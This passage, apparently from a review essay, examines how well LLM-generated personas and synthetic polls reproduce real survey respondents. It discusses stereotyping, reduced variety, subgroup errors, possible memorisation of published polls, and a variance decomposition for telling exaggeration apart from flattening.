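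Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also looked for words that distinguished each group's texts from those of White people. These words included "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz" for the models' Hispanic personas, and "technical", "science" and "god" for real Hispanic participants. The comparison is slightly unfair because the participants had less reason to mention race. A persona prompt opens by stating the person's race, while the survey was presented as a study of how people describe themselves. The difference still matters to researchers who use persona prompts, whatever its cause.

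The simulated answers were also more cheerful. One program that scores the tone of a text from −1 to 1 gave the Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and the real Hispanic participants 0.48. Screening simulated answers only for insults would miss this kind of error.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a later comparison of prompting methods, points to some of the same groups. It reports that self-descriptions from five models had markedly less variety and more group-specific vocabulary for non-binary personas, while those for male personas were among the most varied. Up to 10.5% of the answers for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

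### When the question is about other people

Synthetic respondents may also be asked for their views of other groups. In a 2026 machine learning conference paper, *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared 193 people with five open models on stereotypes of 50 groups, each defined by a combination of traits. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay or transgender women, more negatively than people did, and White heterosexual men more positively.

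Khan and colleagues set a baseline of about 0.32 from how much people's ratings varied between traits. The average Wasserstein distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times that baseline. The researchers also compared accuracy across groups using the four-fifths rule from US employment law, under which a hiring rate for one group below 80% of another's suggests discrimination. All five models fell below this threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and social class.

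This is simulation bias in the strict sense, an overstatement of human prejudice, though part of the gap may be prejudice that the 193 people held but didn't report. Unreported prejudice could explain the harsher ratings of transgender women, but is a less natural explanation for the kinder ratings of White men.

The result also contrasts with the cheerful self-descriptions. A model can write a warm first-person account of a group and still rate the group harshly when asked about it, so a researcher who checks one kind of output learns little about the other.

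Most of these studies are American. In Bangladesh, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Dodds and Danforth) compared human answers to culturally specific questions with those of eight simulated characters, including a Muslim and a supporter of a political party. The human answers did better on every measure, especially empathy and credibility.

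### Names, temperature and star signs

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies that change the prompt or the settings and need no new training. The first replaced the label with a name, such as Darnell Pierre. Names brought answers closer to those of Black respondents, though a gap remained, and they failed for Black men on Llama 2. They helped less for White men and women. Names also cannot help the people who may need them most, since no name indicates that someone is blind or non-binary.

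Raising the temperature did not make the answers as varied as human ones either. Even at 1.4, where GPT-4 became incoherent, only one of the four measures of variety, the share of unusual words, reached the human level.

The third remedy is for designers who want a wide range of reactions and don't need them to match any population. Wang and colleagues compared demographic personas with personas based on political leaning, Myers-Briggs personality type, star sign, or a few random facts such as owning a cat named George. One test question was about the harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without using race, gender, age or disability. Random facts usually produced the widest range, partly because the models kept mentioning those facts in their answers.

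A star sign gives a model little information about what a real Gemini thinks of an app. If it widens the range of answers as much as a demographic label does, then a wide range isn't evidence that a synthetic sample resembles real people. This doesn't matter for brainstorming, where leaving demographics out avoids the stereotypes without any loss, but a study of how women and men differ can't leave them out.

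*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) addresses the misportrayal finding by proposing a way to condition a model to answer as a member of a group would, including on questions about what one political party thinks of the other. Like other work in this line, it replaces the identity label with a long life story, though the model often writes these stories itself.

### Profiles that the model writes itself

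Researchers who want ten thousand synthetic respondents rarely have ten thousand biographies to base them on. Having a model invent the biographies is cheap, and the results read well, but the model's output then determines who is in the sample.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality test and had them describe the person behind each set, including age, gender, race, religion and politics. The test has 24 yes-or-no questions, and one of its scales, psychoticism, is associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The researchers then repeated this with the answers changed so that every person had the highest possible psychoticism score. The table gives the percentage of invented people in each category.

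| Model | Women | White | Conservative | Non-binary | Non-binary, highest psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 89 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 99 | 0.1 | 29 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 62 | 0.6 | 3 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 99 | 43 | 0 | 0.4 |

GPT-4o wrote 826 sets of answers while playing a group of students, about four-fifths of them female. From these same answers, one model produced a population with no women and another produced one that was 91% female. Black people made up 1% or less of every model's population. More disturbingly, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost everyone non-binary when the people were given antisocial traits, and Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the two. The other three models didn't do this, so it is a fault of particular models rather than of language models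 in general.

Repeating the personality test, an obvious quality check, would not have revealed any of this stereotyping. When the invented people retook the test, their scores were close to the originals, at least in the larger and newer models. A model can preserve everything the researcher put into a profile and still fill in the rest from a stereotype.

Personas that start from correct demographics can still produce biased results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, created about a million personas at four levels of increasing model-written detail. They used them with six open models to simulate the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The simulated results moved further left as the amount of model-written detail increased, until every state voted Democratic. In each of the real elections, the Republican candidate won at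 least 25 of the 50 states.

A small political lean in each invented detail is enough to cause this. Suppose that a state's voters are 65% Republican, and that each detail a model adds to a profile lowers the odds of a Republican vote by a tenth. After ten details, the odds have fallen from 1.86 to 0.65, and the simulated state is 39% Republican. Each detail, such as a taste for hiking or a job in a community centre, is believable on its own, so the lean shows only in the total. This also explains why a richer profile can make a simulation worse. Unlike details taken from a real person, which add information about that person, invented details add only more of the model's assumptions.

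Li and colleagues conclude that the field needs a science of persona generation to replace improvised prompts. Until then, it is sensible to run the same simulation with and without the invented detail, and to distrust any result that appears only with it.

### Whether to simulate a group at all

Wang and colleagues would object to replacing people with models even if the models made none of these errors. One of their two reasons is that it continues a practice of speaking for others. Their main example is disability, where people without a disability have often spoken for those who have one. Many autistic people have asked for accommodations and less stigma, but carers and relatives, who have often been heard first, have pressed for medical treatment. Designers have worn blindfolds to learn what blind people need, and have come away with a poor idea of how blind people live. Researchers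 who use synthetic respondents might likewise fail to ask the people they want to learn about.

The other reason is that a persona prompt treats identity as fixed. Describing a person only as "a Black woman" assumes that this shapes her answer to every question. In one test, GPT-4 began its replies with "Hey girl!" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a White man. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists this kind of essentialism as one of the six fallacies. It still defends using language models for role-play and for trying out hypotheses quickly, provided researchers validate the results against human data.

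Both objections are stronger in some cases than in others. Wang and colleagues think replacing people with models is most harmful when the question is what life is like for a group, because only its members can answer with authority, and least harmful when the task is labelling text. They also accept that simulation can be justified when it supplements human participants (in a pilot study, for example), when recruiting people would cost too much, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material.

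The case for using simulated answers in pilot studies seems strong, because real group members answer later and their answers can override the simulated ones. Saving money is a weaker reason to simulate answers, because surveys usually cost the most for small and hard-to-reach groups, whose simulated answers are the hardest to check.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) makes a different kind of reply, which is that members are not always the best guide to their own group. Each person knows mostly people like themselves, while a model has read text from many parts of a large group. If a researcher averages *k* answers to estimate a group's view, the expected squared error is

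*b*² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V* / *k*,

where *b* is the bias, *V* is the variance of single answers, and *γ* is the share of that variance that the answers have in common, which averaging can't remove. Take invented values of *b* = 0.2, *V* = 1 and *γ* = 0.05 for people, and *b* = 0.3, *V* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.5 for a model. With five answers each, the model's error is smaller, 0.21 against 0.28. With a hundred, the people's error falls to 0.10 and the model's only to 0.19.

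So a model could be more accurate than a very small panel of group members, but not a large one unless the model is also less biased. The paper predicts that models will do well for large, diverse groups and that people will remain preferable for close-knit groups about which models have learned mainly stereotypes. Blind and non-binary people may well be in the second category. The argument concerns only accuracy, so it doesn't address the objection that people have a right to be asked.

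The most sympathetic reason to simulate people is to spare them distress, but this assumes that they would rather not take part. Wang and colleagues noticed that many participants answered the question about their lives with emotional personal stories, and suspected that these participants had wanted to answer it themselves. Simulations are also hard to trust on distressing topics. Rating stereotypes of one's own group is among the most unpleasant survey tasks, and all five models that Khan and colleagues tested on it were least faithful about some of the people a simulation would be meant to protect.

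## Synthetic polls compared with real polls

Poll questions have fixed answers, so a researcher can state a simulation's error in percentage points. If 70% of Black adults in a real poll disapprove of the president and 85% of simulated Black adults do, the simulation is off by 15 points, and anyone can judge whether an error that size matters for their purpose. Good polls are also plentiful, and many report results by sex, race, education and party.

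In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, which compared digital twins' survey answers with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with larger errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith and colleagues (2026) report that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew is not a neutral judge, because its own business is surveying people. Other tests, using other methods, mostly agree with its findings about subgroups, though not always about the direction of the error.

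### One distortion, two faults

One distortion can produce both exaggerated differences between groups and near-universal answers, even though the two seem to conflict because groups that agree almost unanimously can't differ by much. Suppose a model's probability of answering yes for each group exactly matches the share of that group who would, and feedback training or a low temperature then makes its more likely answers even more likely. The invented figures below use a temperature of one third, which cubes the odds of each answer.

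| Real share saying yes, group A | Group B | Simulated share, group A | Group B | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 64.6% | 35.4% | 29.2 points |
| 70% | 60% | 92.7% | 77.1% | 15.6 points |
| 90% | 80% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 points |

The real gap between women and men is 10 points in every case. The simulated gap is nearly three times as large when opinion is evenly divided. It almost disappears when most people in both groups agree, because the simulated agreement is almost total. A researcher could wrongly conclude that women and men are deeply divided on one issue and agree on another.

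The other possible explanation, overweighting a group's distinctive traits, would also widen the gaps, but there is no obvious reason for it to push a shared opinion towards 100%. The near-universal answers therefore suggest that this kind of sharpening caused at least part of the error.

A more recent paper, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), compared three leading models with ten surveys of the US and Canada, on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Sharpening would also explain part of this result, but not all of it. It leaves groups in their real order on a yes-or-no question, and the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, so some of their estimates of how the groups would answer must have been inaccurate before sharpening.

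### The same answer for every group

Ratto also compared the models' answers for each group with a simple baseline, which gave every group, regardless of sex or income, the survey's overall average for each question. The models were less accurate than this baseline.

Using the overall average for every group can be more accurate than using a model's estimate for each group, because on most questions real groups differ by only a few points. If 52% of women and 48% of men support a policy, and 50% of everyone does, an estimate of 50% for both groups is off by two points each time. A model that returns 60% for women and 54% for men gets the direction of the gap right and its size nearly right, but is off by eight points for women and six for men.

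The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the average has to come from a real survey. A model that does worse than the average may still capture some differences between groups. In the example, most of the model's error is in the topline. But if the topline were the only problem, the models would at least have identified the groups that differ from the rest, and they rarely did.

In practice, Ratto's evidence still counts against the common hope that a model could fill in subgroup results for a pollster whose human sample is large enough for an overall figure but too small to break down. On that evidence, the pollster would do better on average to assume that the subgroups don't differ at all.

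Across all the questions, the models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On specific questions, they erased differences between groups in access to services and other parts of lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. Erasing these differences could mislead a health department. If it asked synthetic respondents whether they could get an appointment, it might miss a gap between rich and poor and see nothing to fix.

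Models misrepresented groups in different ways, sometimes even when the group and the question were the same. Because their errors differ, averaging several models might cancel some of them, but a correction developed for one model may not work for another.

### An early test with matching averages

Researchers knew well before 2026 that synthetic polls could get the topline right and the detail wrong. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They built personas from the characteristics of real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, and had the model rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale on which higher numbers mean warmer feelings.

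According to the *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, simply telling the model to imagine being a certain person often led to refusals or to loose prose that was hard to score. Telling it to answer from that person's perspective, with only the political knowledge the person would have, reduced the refusals. Asking for a table of scores solved the remaining problems.

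The simulated averages were close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little and the regression coefficients were often wrong. A regression coefficient here is the difference in warmth associated with one characteristic, such as age, among people who are otherwise alike. For example, older people might rate labour unions 4 points colder than younger people of the same party and income in the real survey, but 3 points warmer in the simulation. The average rating can be identical in both, even though the simulation reverses the relationship between age and feelings about unions.

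Too little variation does its own harm, by making chance differences look solid. Take 800 women and 800 men whose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

25 × √(1/800 + 1/800) = 1.25,

so a 2-point difference is only 1.6 standard errors and most researchers would call it inconclusive. Halve the standard deviation, as a flat simulation might, and the same 2 points become 3.2 standard errors. The researcher would report a firm gender difference on the strength of the model's lack of variety.

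Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, complain that later research has generally cited Bisbee and colleagues as an example of how well language models do. They add that the Bisbee study also found that ChatGPT did worse when the personas left out party and ideology.

### Repeatable answers and rare combinations

Bisbee and colleagues also got significantly different results from the same prompt over three months, and small changes in wording shifted the distribution of answers. This is a serious defect in a scientific instrument, because nobody could repeat the study and expect the same result.

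Newer models may have improved on this. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, using 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and three human samples recruited on Prolific. The data comprised 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables. They generated the synthetic respondents in a single batch, one after another, or by creating a diverse set of personas and expanding it into a larger sample. *Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), reports that the synthetic samples could become surprisingly consistent over time without becoming equally good at reproducing people's answers.

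A developer is less likely to change a model during a three-week test than during a three-month one. Still, the result suggests that companies should not rely on repeating a synthetic survey to check its accuracy. Getting the same answer twice shows that the model is stable, but it may have made the same mistake about older customers both times.

A model whose answers are stable over time can still give different answers when the prompt changes. Kennedy and colleagues tested 18 models against the CCES, a large academic survey of American voters, and found that changing only the order of the details in a persona could shift the overall result by ten points or more. For example, "a Black man, 60, Republican" and "a Republican, 60, Black man" describe the same person in a different order. A researcher who tries several orders and keeps the one that best matches a known poll has fitted the prompt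 to that poll, and has little reason to expect the match to hold on the next question.

The models also did worse for less common kinds of people, such as Black Republicans. Most of the training text about Black voters concerns Democrats, and most of the text about Republicans concerns White people, so the two labels suggest different answers. It is a plausible guess that the order of the details affects which label counts for more. If so, these people's simulated answers should change most when the order changes. A 30-point error for a group that makes up 1% of the sample would move the overall result by only 0.3 points.

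### Verasight's series of tests

Verasight, an American company, has tested synthetic polling repeatedly since 2025. It sells surveys of real people, so it gains if synthetic polls fail, though some of the results it reports favour them.

In the first test, the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris (2025, *Your Polls On ChatGPT*) created synthetic versions of 1,500 people who had answered a survey in June 2025, giving each the demographic and political characteristics of the real respondent. On approval of President Trump and voting intention for Congress, the error ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Two real polls of 1,500 randomly chosen people would differ by about 1.5 points on average by chance if opinion were evenly split, so an error of 4 points is mediocre and one of 23 makes a poll useless.

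According to an excerpt in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. The missing "don't know" answers matter little for presidential approval. But on an obscure issue, where many people have no opinion, a simulation that always gives one would show a public debate that doesn't exist.

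Morris found an average error of 8 points for demographic subgroups. The error reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump, and 30 points for the smallest subgroups. *Synthetic Data vs Real Human Responses to Your Questions* (Morris and Leff, 2026) later gave the average subgroup error as 10 points.

How much of this error can be attributed to the model depends on the size of the group. In a sample of 1,500, a group that makes up 12% of the population supplies about 180 people, and the standard error of its result is at most 3.7 points. A 15-point miss is about four times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A group at 1% supplies 15 people, with a standard error of up to 13 points. A 30-point miss is only 2.3 standard errors, and it is the largest among many comparisons, so much of it could be due to chance. The human poll is therefore a weak standard for small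 groups, which are the ones people most want to simulate.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that upgrading to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did not reliably improve accuracy, and one question about immigration was off by 11.3 points. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the strongest system its researchers could build. It came within 2.1 points of the real figure for Trump approval and 1.8 points for voting intention, about as close as a second human poll would come. On newer questions, the error was as high as 12.8 points. Adding more simulated people didn't help, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a model's inaccurate portrayal of a group such as Republicans.

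### How party errors cancel

The same test shows what a decent topline can hide:

| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 points |
| Democrats | 13.8 points |
| Republicans | 11.7 points |
| Independents | 10.4 points |

The overall result is a weighted average of the three party groups' results. If all three had erred in the same direction on every question, the overall error would have been between 10.4 and 13.8 points. It was 6.6 points, which means much of the error must have cancelled out between the groups.

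Verasight found that the simulation pulled groups toward an even split. Random answering would do this. If a fraction *r* of the simulated people choose yes or no by coin toss, a group whose real share is *p* will come out at

(1 − *r*)*p* + *r*/2.

With *r* = 0.3, if 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans hold a view, the synthetic poll shows 78% and 22%. Each party's figure is off by 12 points, but with equal numbers in each party, the overall figure is still exactly 50%.

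I doubt that coin tosses fully explain the errors. Independents are already close to evenly split on many partisan questions, so coin tosses should have given nearly the right results for them, but those results were also more than 10 points off.

A pull toward the middle is also the opposite of what Smith and colleagues reported. The two findings can both be true because they concern different groups. A model that gave too much weight to race and age and too little to party would exaggerate demographic differences and make partisans too moderate. Alternatively, the findings may differ because the teams built their twins differently. In either case, shrinking or stretching every simulated difference would not necessarily make a synthetic poll more accurate. Researchers need to measure how strongly group membership affects the answers separately for each kind of group.

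### Polls the model may have read

All of Verasight's good results are on questions that pollsters ask constantly. News sites have published thousands of figures for Trump's approval, and a model trained on those sites may recall roughly what they were without simulating anybody. A synthetic poll on such a question is therefore informative only if it is more accurate than the previous real poll.

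Headlines report a poll's overall figure, while results for subgroups such as Hispanic women or men without a degree are in tables that fewer people copy and discuss. A model that relied on memorized polls would therefore be accurate overall but inaccurate for subgroups, which is the pattern that Verasight keeps finding.

There is another explanation for the same pattern, however. The constantly polled questions are also the most partisan ones, and party nearly settles the answer. Suppose a sample is 32% Democratic, 31% Republican and 37% independent, and that 5%, 88% and 35% of these groups approve of the president. Overall approval is

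0.32 × 5% + 0.31 × 88% + 0.37 × 35% = 42%.

A model can get this right with only three rough figures and without any polls from that month. But it does need the party mix, which comes from the real respondents it is copying. The census counts people by age and race but not by party, so this kind of synthetic poll depends on a recent survey of real people.

To tell memory from inference, researchers need questions whose answers can't have been in the model's training data. Morris chose one question because it postdated that data, and the same report describes even larger differences between model and human answers on questions beyond the training data. This fits memorisation, but the differences may also be larger because party is a poor guide to people's answers on the new questions. The clearest test would be a question that is both new and strongly partisan, such as approval of a president's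 decision in the week it is announced. If models did well on that question, memory could not be the reason.

The problem affects academic benchmarks too. The supporting information to Bisbee and colleagues' study has a section on whether the election survey was in ChatGPT's training data. Commercial claims deserve the most suspicion. *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* is a sales document from StatSocial, a company that offers digital twins of American adults. It advertises an average error of 3.3 points, between the 1 to 3 points it quotes for polls with random samples and the 5 to 6 it quotes for online panels that anyone can join. The benchmarks are figures from sources such as Pew, Gallup, the Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve, and the 2024 election result. Unless the model's training ended before those figures came out, a low error on them may be partly recall. An average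 over whole populations would also hide errors for subgroups, as Verasight's topline hid a 14-point error for Democrats.

### The Senate races of 2026

An election that hasn't happened yet is a much better test of a synthetic poll, because the result can't be in the model's training data. It also lets researchers compare the synthetic poll with actual votes instead of another survey.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. It measures error in the margin between the two main parties' candidates, using the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss), which gives large misses extra weight. The error was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 points for averages of real polls taken on the same day. These figures look worse than they are beside the ones above, because moving one point of support from one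 candidate to the other changes the margin by two. An 8.3-point error in the margin is about 4 points in each candidate's share.

The real polling averages were more accurate than the synthetic data, whose squared errors were about 1.7 times as large, but with only 14 races a difference of that size could be due to chance. A polling average is also a demanding benchmark, because it pools many surveys and so should beat most single polls. A company deciding whether to pay for one poll would want to know how synthetic data compares with a single poll.

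Most American states vote much as they did last time, so a model that had memorised earlier results could look like a fair forecaster without representing anyone's current views. A natural comparison would be a forecast based only on each state's previous vote.

Ballots are secret, so an election's official count doesn't record how groups such as Black voters or women voted. Those figures come from surveys.

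### Better results in Chile and in market research

The most encouraging academic result comes from Chile, where researchers had several GPT, Llama and Qwen models answer questions from a survey of a random sample of the public. They tested 128 combinations of prompt, model and question, with about 1,480 synthetic respondents in each. On questions about trust, accuracy and the F1 score were both above 90%. The F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives a certain answer with the share of people who gave that answer that it correctly identifies.

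Both numbers are impressive only if the answers were hard to guess. Suppose that 90% of Chileans distrust political parties. A program that says "distrust" for everybody has an accuracy of 90%. It is right 90% of the time when it gives that answer, and it finds everyone who gave it, so its F1 score for "distrust" is

2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.95.

Such a program would also report that 100% of people distrust parties, whether they are young or old, rich or poor. I don't know whether the models did this. But a model can be highly accurate on a lopsided question while erasing every difference between groups, and the researchers tested for sociodemographic biases separately.

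The score also can't show whether models represent Chileans better than Americans. It counts matches with individual answers, while Verasight measures gaps between percentages, and matching individuals is easy when most people give the same answer. In the Taiwanese data that Ku and colleagues used, always guessing the most common answer would have been right less than half the time, so 90% accuracy there would have been much stronger evidence of a model's skill. A fair comparison between countries would use the same questions and models in each, with a score that accounts for how divided each public is. Where researchers have used local questions, as Prama and colleagues did in Bangladesh, the models have done worse than people. A model's performance in the US or Canada is weak evidence that it will work in a country that appears much less in its training text.

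In market research, the usual example is still the study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, which reported 90% of human consistency across 57 surveys. Popular AI (2026), in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, points out that the human participants rated how willing they would be to buy products they had only read about. Their answers were hypothetical, so matching them isn't the same as predicting what people will actually buy.

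The score is also a more lenient measure than polling error. It measures how well the simulation tracks which products people prefer, so a simulation that rated every product a full point too high would score just as well. That is fine for a company choosing among ten toothpastes, but a company that wants to know whether enough people will buy the winner also needs the level of the ratings to be right.

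A simulation can rank products correctly for the whole market and still be wrong about subgroups. If 80% of customers prefer mint and the other 20%, all over 60, prefer something milder, a simulation in which everyone prefers mint will still correctly rank mint first.

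## How far group membership decides a simulated answer

Two common complaints about synthetic samples seem to contradict each other. One is that language models flatten groups, so that every simulated Republican gives much the same answers, and the other is that they caricature groups, so that Republicans and Democrats seem much farther apart than they are. Pew's twins exaggerated the gaps between demographic groups, Verasight's narrowed the gap between the parties, and studies of written answers found sameness for every identity they tested. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) combines the complaints, listing it as a consistent finding that simulated samples "flatten or caricature groups".

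The complaints are compatible because they concern different parts of the variation in people's answers. But either fault raises the share of variation that group membership explains, as the invented figures on trust in the police showed, and this has caused some confusion.

### Variation within groups and between them

Variance is the average squared distance of answers from their overall average. For any division of people into groups, it splits exactly into two parts:

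total variance = *W* + *B*.

Here *W* is the variance within groups, averaged over the groups, and *B* is the variance of the group averages around the overall average (larger groups count for more in both). The share that group membership explains is then

*η*² = *B* / (*B* + *W*),

which statisticians call eta-squared. It is 0 when all groups have the same average. It reaches 1 when the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer.

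Suppose two equally large groups mark their opinions on a slider from 1 to 5 and average 3.0 and 3.6. Each average is 0.3 from the overall average of 3.3, so the variance between groups, *B*, is 0.3², or 0.09. If the variance within groups, *W*, is 0.81, group membership explains 0.09 / 0.90, or 10% of the variation. If a simulation gets both averages exactly right but has a *W* of only 0.045, group membership explains 0.09 / 0.135, or 67%.

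Here flattening alone caused the over-determination. A model that left *W* at 0.81 but moved the averages to about 2.0 and 4.6 would also score 67%.

If a simulation multiplies the gaps between group averages by *k* and the variance within groups, *W*, by *c*, it multiplies the odds *η*² / (1 − *η*²) by *k*² / *c*. Raising *η*² from 10% to 67% raises the odds from 1/9 to 2, a factor of 18. This can happen because *W* falls to an eighteenth of its original value, because the gaps become 4.2 times as wide, or because the gaps double and *W* falls to two ninths. A researcher needs *B* and *W* separately to know which has happened.

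### A benchmark on two surveys

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July 2026) makes the boldest claim that models caricature groups. This benchmark uses 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey. The human data cover 14,704 Americans interviewed since 2016 and 91,774 people in 63 countries. The four models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Each received a short demographic profile of a real respondent and either chose one answer or gave a probability for every option.

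Chen and colleagues define a stereotyping index as *η*² among the simulated answers minus *η*² among the real ones. The index was positive for every model on both surveys. In one of the largest differences, political views explained about 10% of the variation in whether Americans think men should work while women look after the home, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. In another, on confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

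The paper concludes that models stereotype groups and do not flatten them. It uses "flattening" to mean washing out the differences between groups, which would be a smaller *B*. Wang and colleagues, who popularized the term, were mainly concerned with lost variety within each group, a smaller *W*. A smaller *W* is one of the things that raises the index, so a positive index can't establish that models do not flatten groups in this sense.

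For the question about banks, though, flattening can't be the whole explanation. The answers are coded 1 ("a great deal" of confidence), 2 ("only some") and 3 ("hardly any"). Suppose that the real average is about 2.1 in every political category and the total variance is 0.47, which is plausible given that only 13% to 24% in any category express a great deal of confidence. Then *B* is 1.5% of 0.47, or 0.007. A group that averages 2.1 can't be unanimous when answers are whole numbers. At its most uniform, nine in ten members answer 2 and one in ten answers 3, for a variance of 0.09. With the averages left alone, then, *η*² can't rise above about 0.007 / 0.097, or 7%. To reach 67%, the model must have moved the averages apart. (The slider in the earlier example avoids this limit because it allows answers between whole numbers.)

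Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly, by comparing how many people in each group gave answers at the high end of the scale, which is much better evidence of caricature than the index. For Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. When asked whether people or the government should be responsible for providing for everyone, real respondents with different levels of education differed by under 5 points and simulated ones by 74. A company using the simulation to find the group keenest on something would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and 72% of the international ones.

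Typical exaggeration is far milder than the headline figures. The index can only be calculated for answers that form a scale, so on the American survey it rests on three questions. Its median there was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and prompt. Some of even that may be due to chance, because the human *η*² comes from the full dataset but the models' comes from about 100 respondents per question, and group averages vary more by chance in small samples. If *n* people fall into *g* groups that don't really differ, the expected *η*² is (*g* − 1) / (*n* − 1). For seven political categories and 100 people, that is 6%, about as large as the median index. Chance also widens the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups. It can't produce 67% or a 74-point gap, but it makes the medians hard to interpret.

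Treating demographics as decisive did not make the models good at predicting individuals. On the American questions, a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only tied with it. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table. Greater capability did not reduce stereotyping, as Sonnet 4.6 generally had a higher index than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

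### Measuring the two parts separately

Unlike the benchmark, Suchecki and Florès reported the two parts of the variance side by side. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona prompt listed the person's country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 ratings of personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions. The figures in the table are averages over the 15 questions, scaled so that the total variance of real people's answers is 1.

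| | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The explained part corresponds to *B* and the rest to *W*, with the whole persona in place of a single group label. Gemini's explained part is 3.2 times the human one, and its unexplained part is 3.2 times smaller, so exaggeration and lost variety contribute equally to its over-determination. For GPT-5 mini, the factors are 2.4 and 5.5, so it exaggerates less than Gemini but loses more variety. Gemini ran at temperature zero, which by itself suppresses random variation, yet GPT-5 mini had less unexplained variance than Gemini even at its default setting.

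Repeating the questions restores little of the missing variety. When Suchecki and Florès asked the same GPT-5 mini personas the same questions three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain.

The averages hide large differences between questions, and the same model can exaggerate the effect of group membership on one question and understate it on another. On trust in other people, the persona-driven part of Gemini's answers varied more than real people's answers do in total. On interest in politics, GPT-5 mini made 89% of its respondents "quite interested", compared with 33% of real ones. This left so little variation that the persona explained less variance than the same characteristics do among real people.

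How much a model relies on group membership also depends on what else is in the prompt. GPT-5 mini's answers varied less by country than people's answers do (0.037 against 0.060), but nearly five times as much by personal values. It relied especially on values worded much like the question. Belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variation in its answers on reducing income differences, but only 14% in people's. If a prompt contains only demographics, as in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, the model has no personal values to draw on and may rely entirely on the group label. That would explain why the benchmark found that country influenced simulated answers too much, while Suchecki and Florès found that it influenced GPT-5 mini's answers too little.

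Other recent tests also find gaps of the wrong size. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's answers to 22 questions before Baltimore-area residents answered them in a survey, so the model could not have memorised the results. The variance of the simulated answers averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.10 among residents. The model ranked the questions fairly well by the difference between Black and White residents' answers when the direction of the difference counted (a rank correlation of 0.68), but not when only its size counted (−0.05).

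Like many researchers, Bafna and colleagues express group differences in standard deviations, and for simulated answers they use the simulation's own standard deviation. This again mixes the two parts of the variance. A simulation with the right gap but a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.10 would appear to exaggerate the gap by a factor of √(0.10 / 0.06), or about 1.3.

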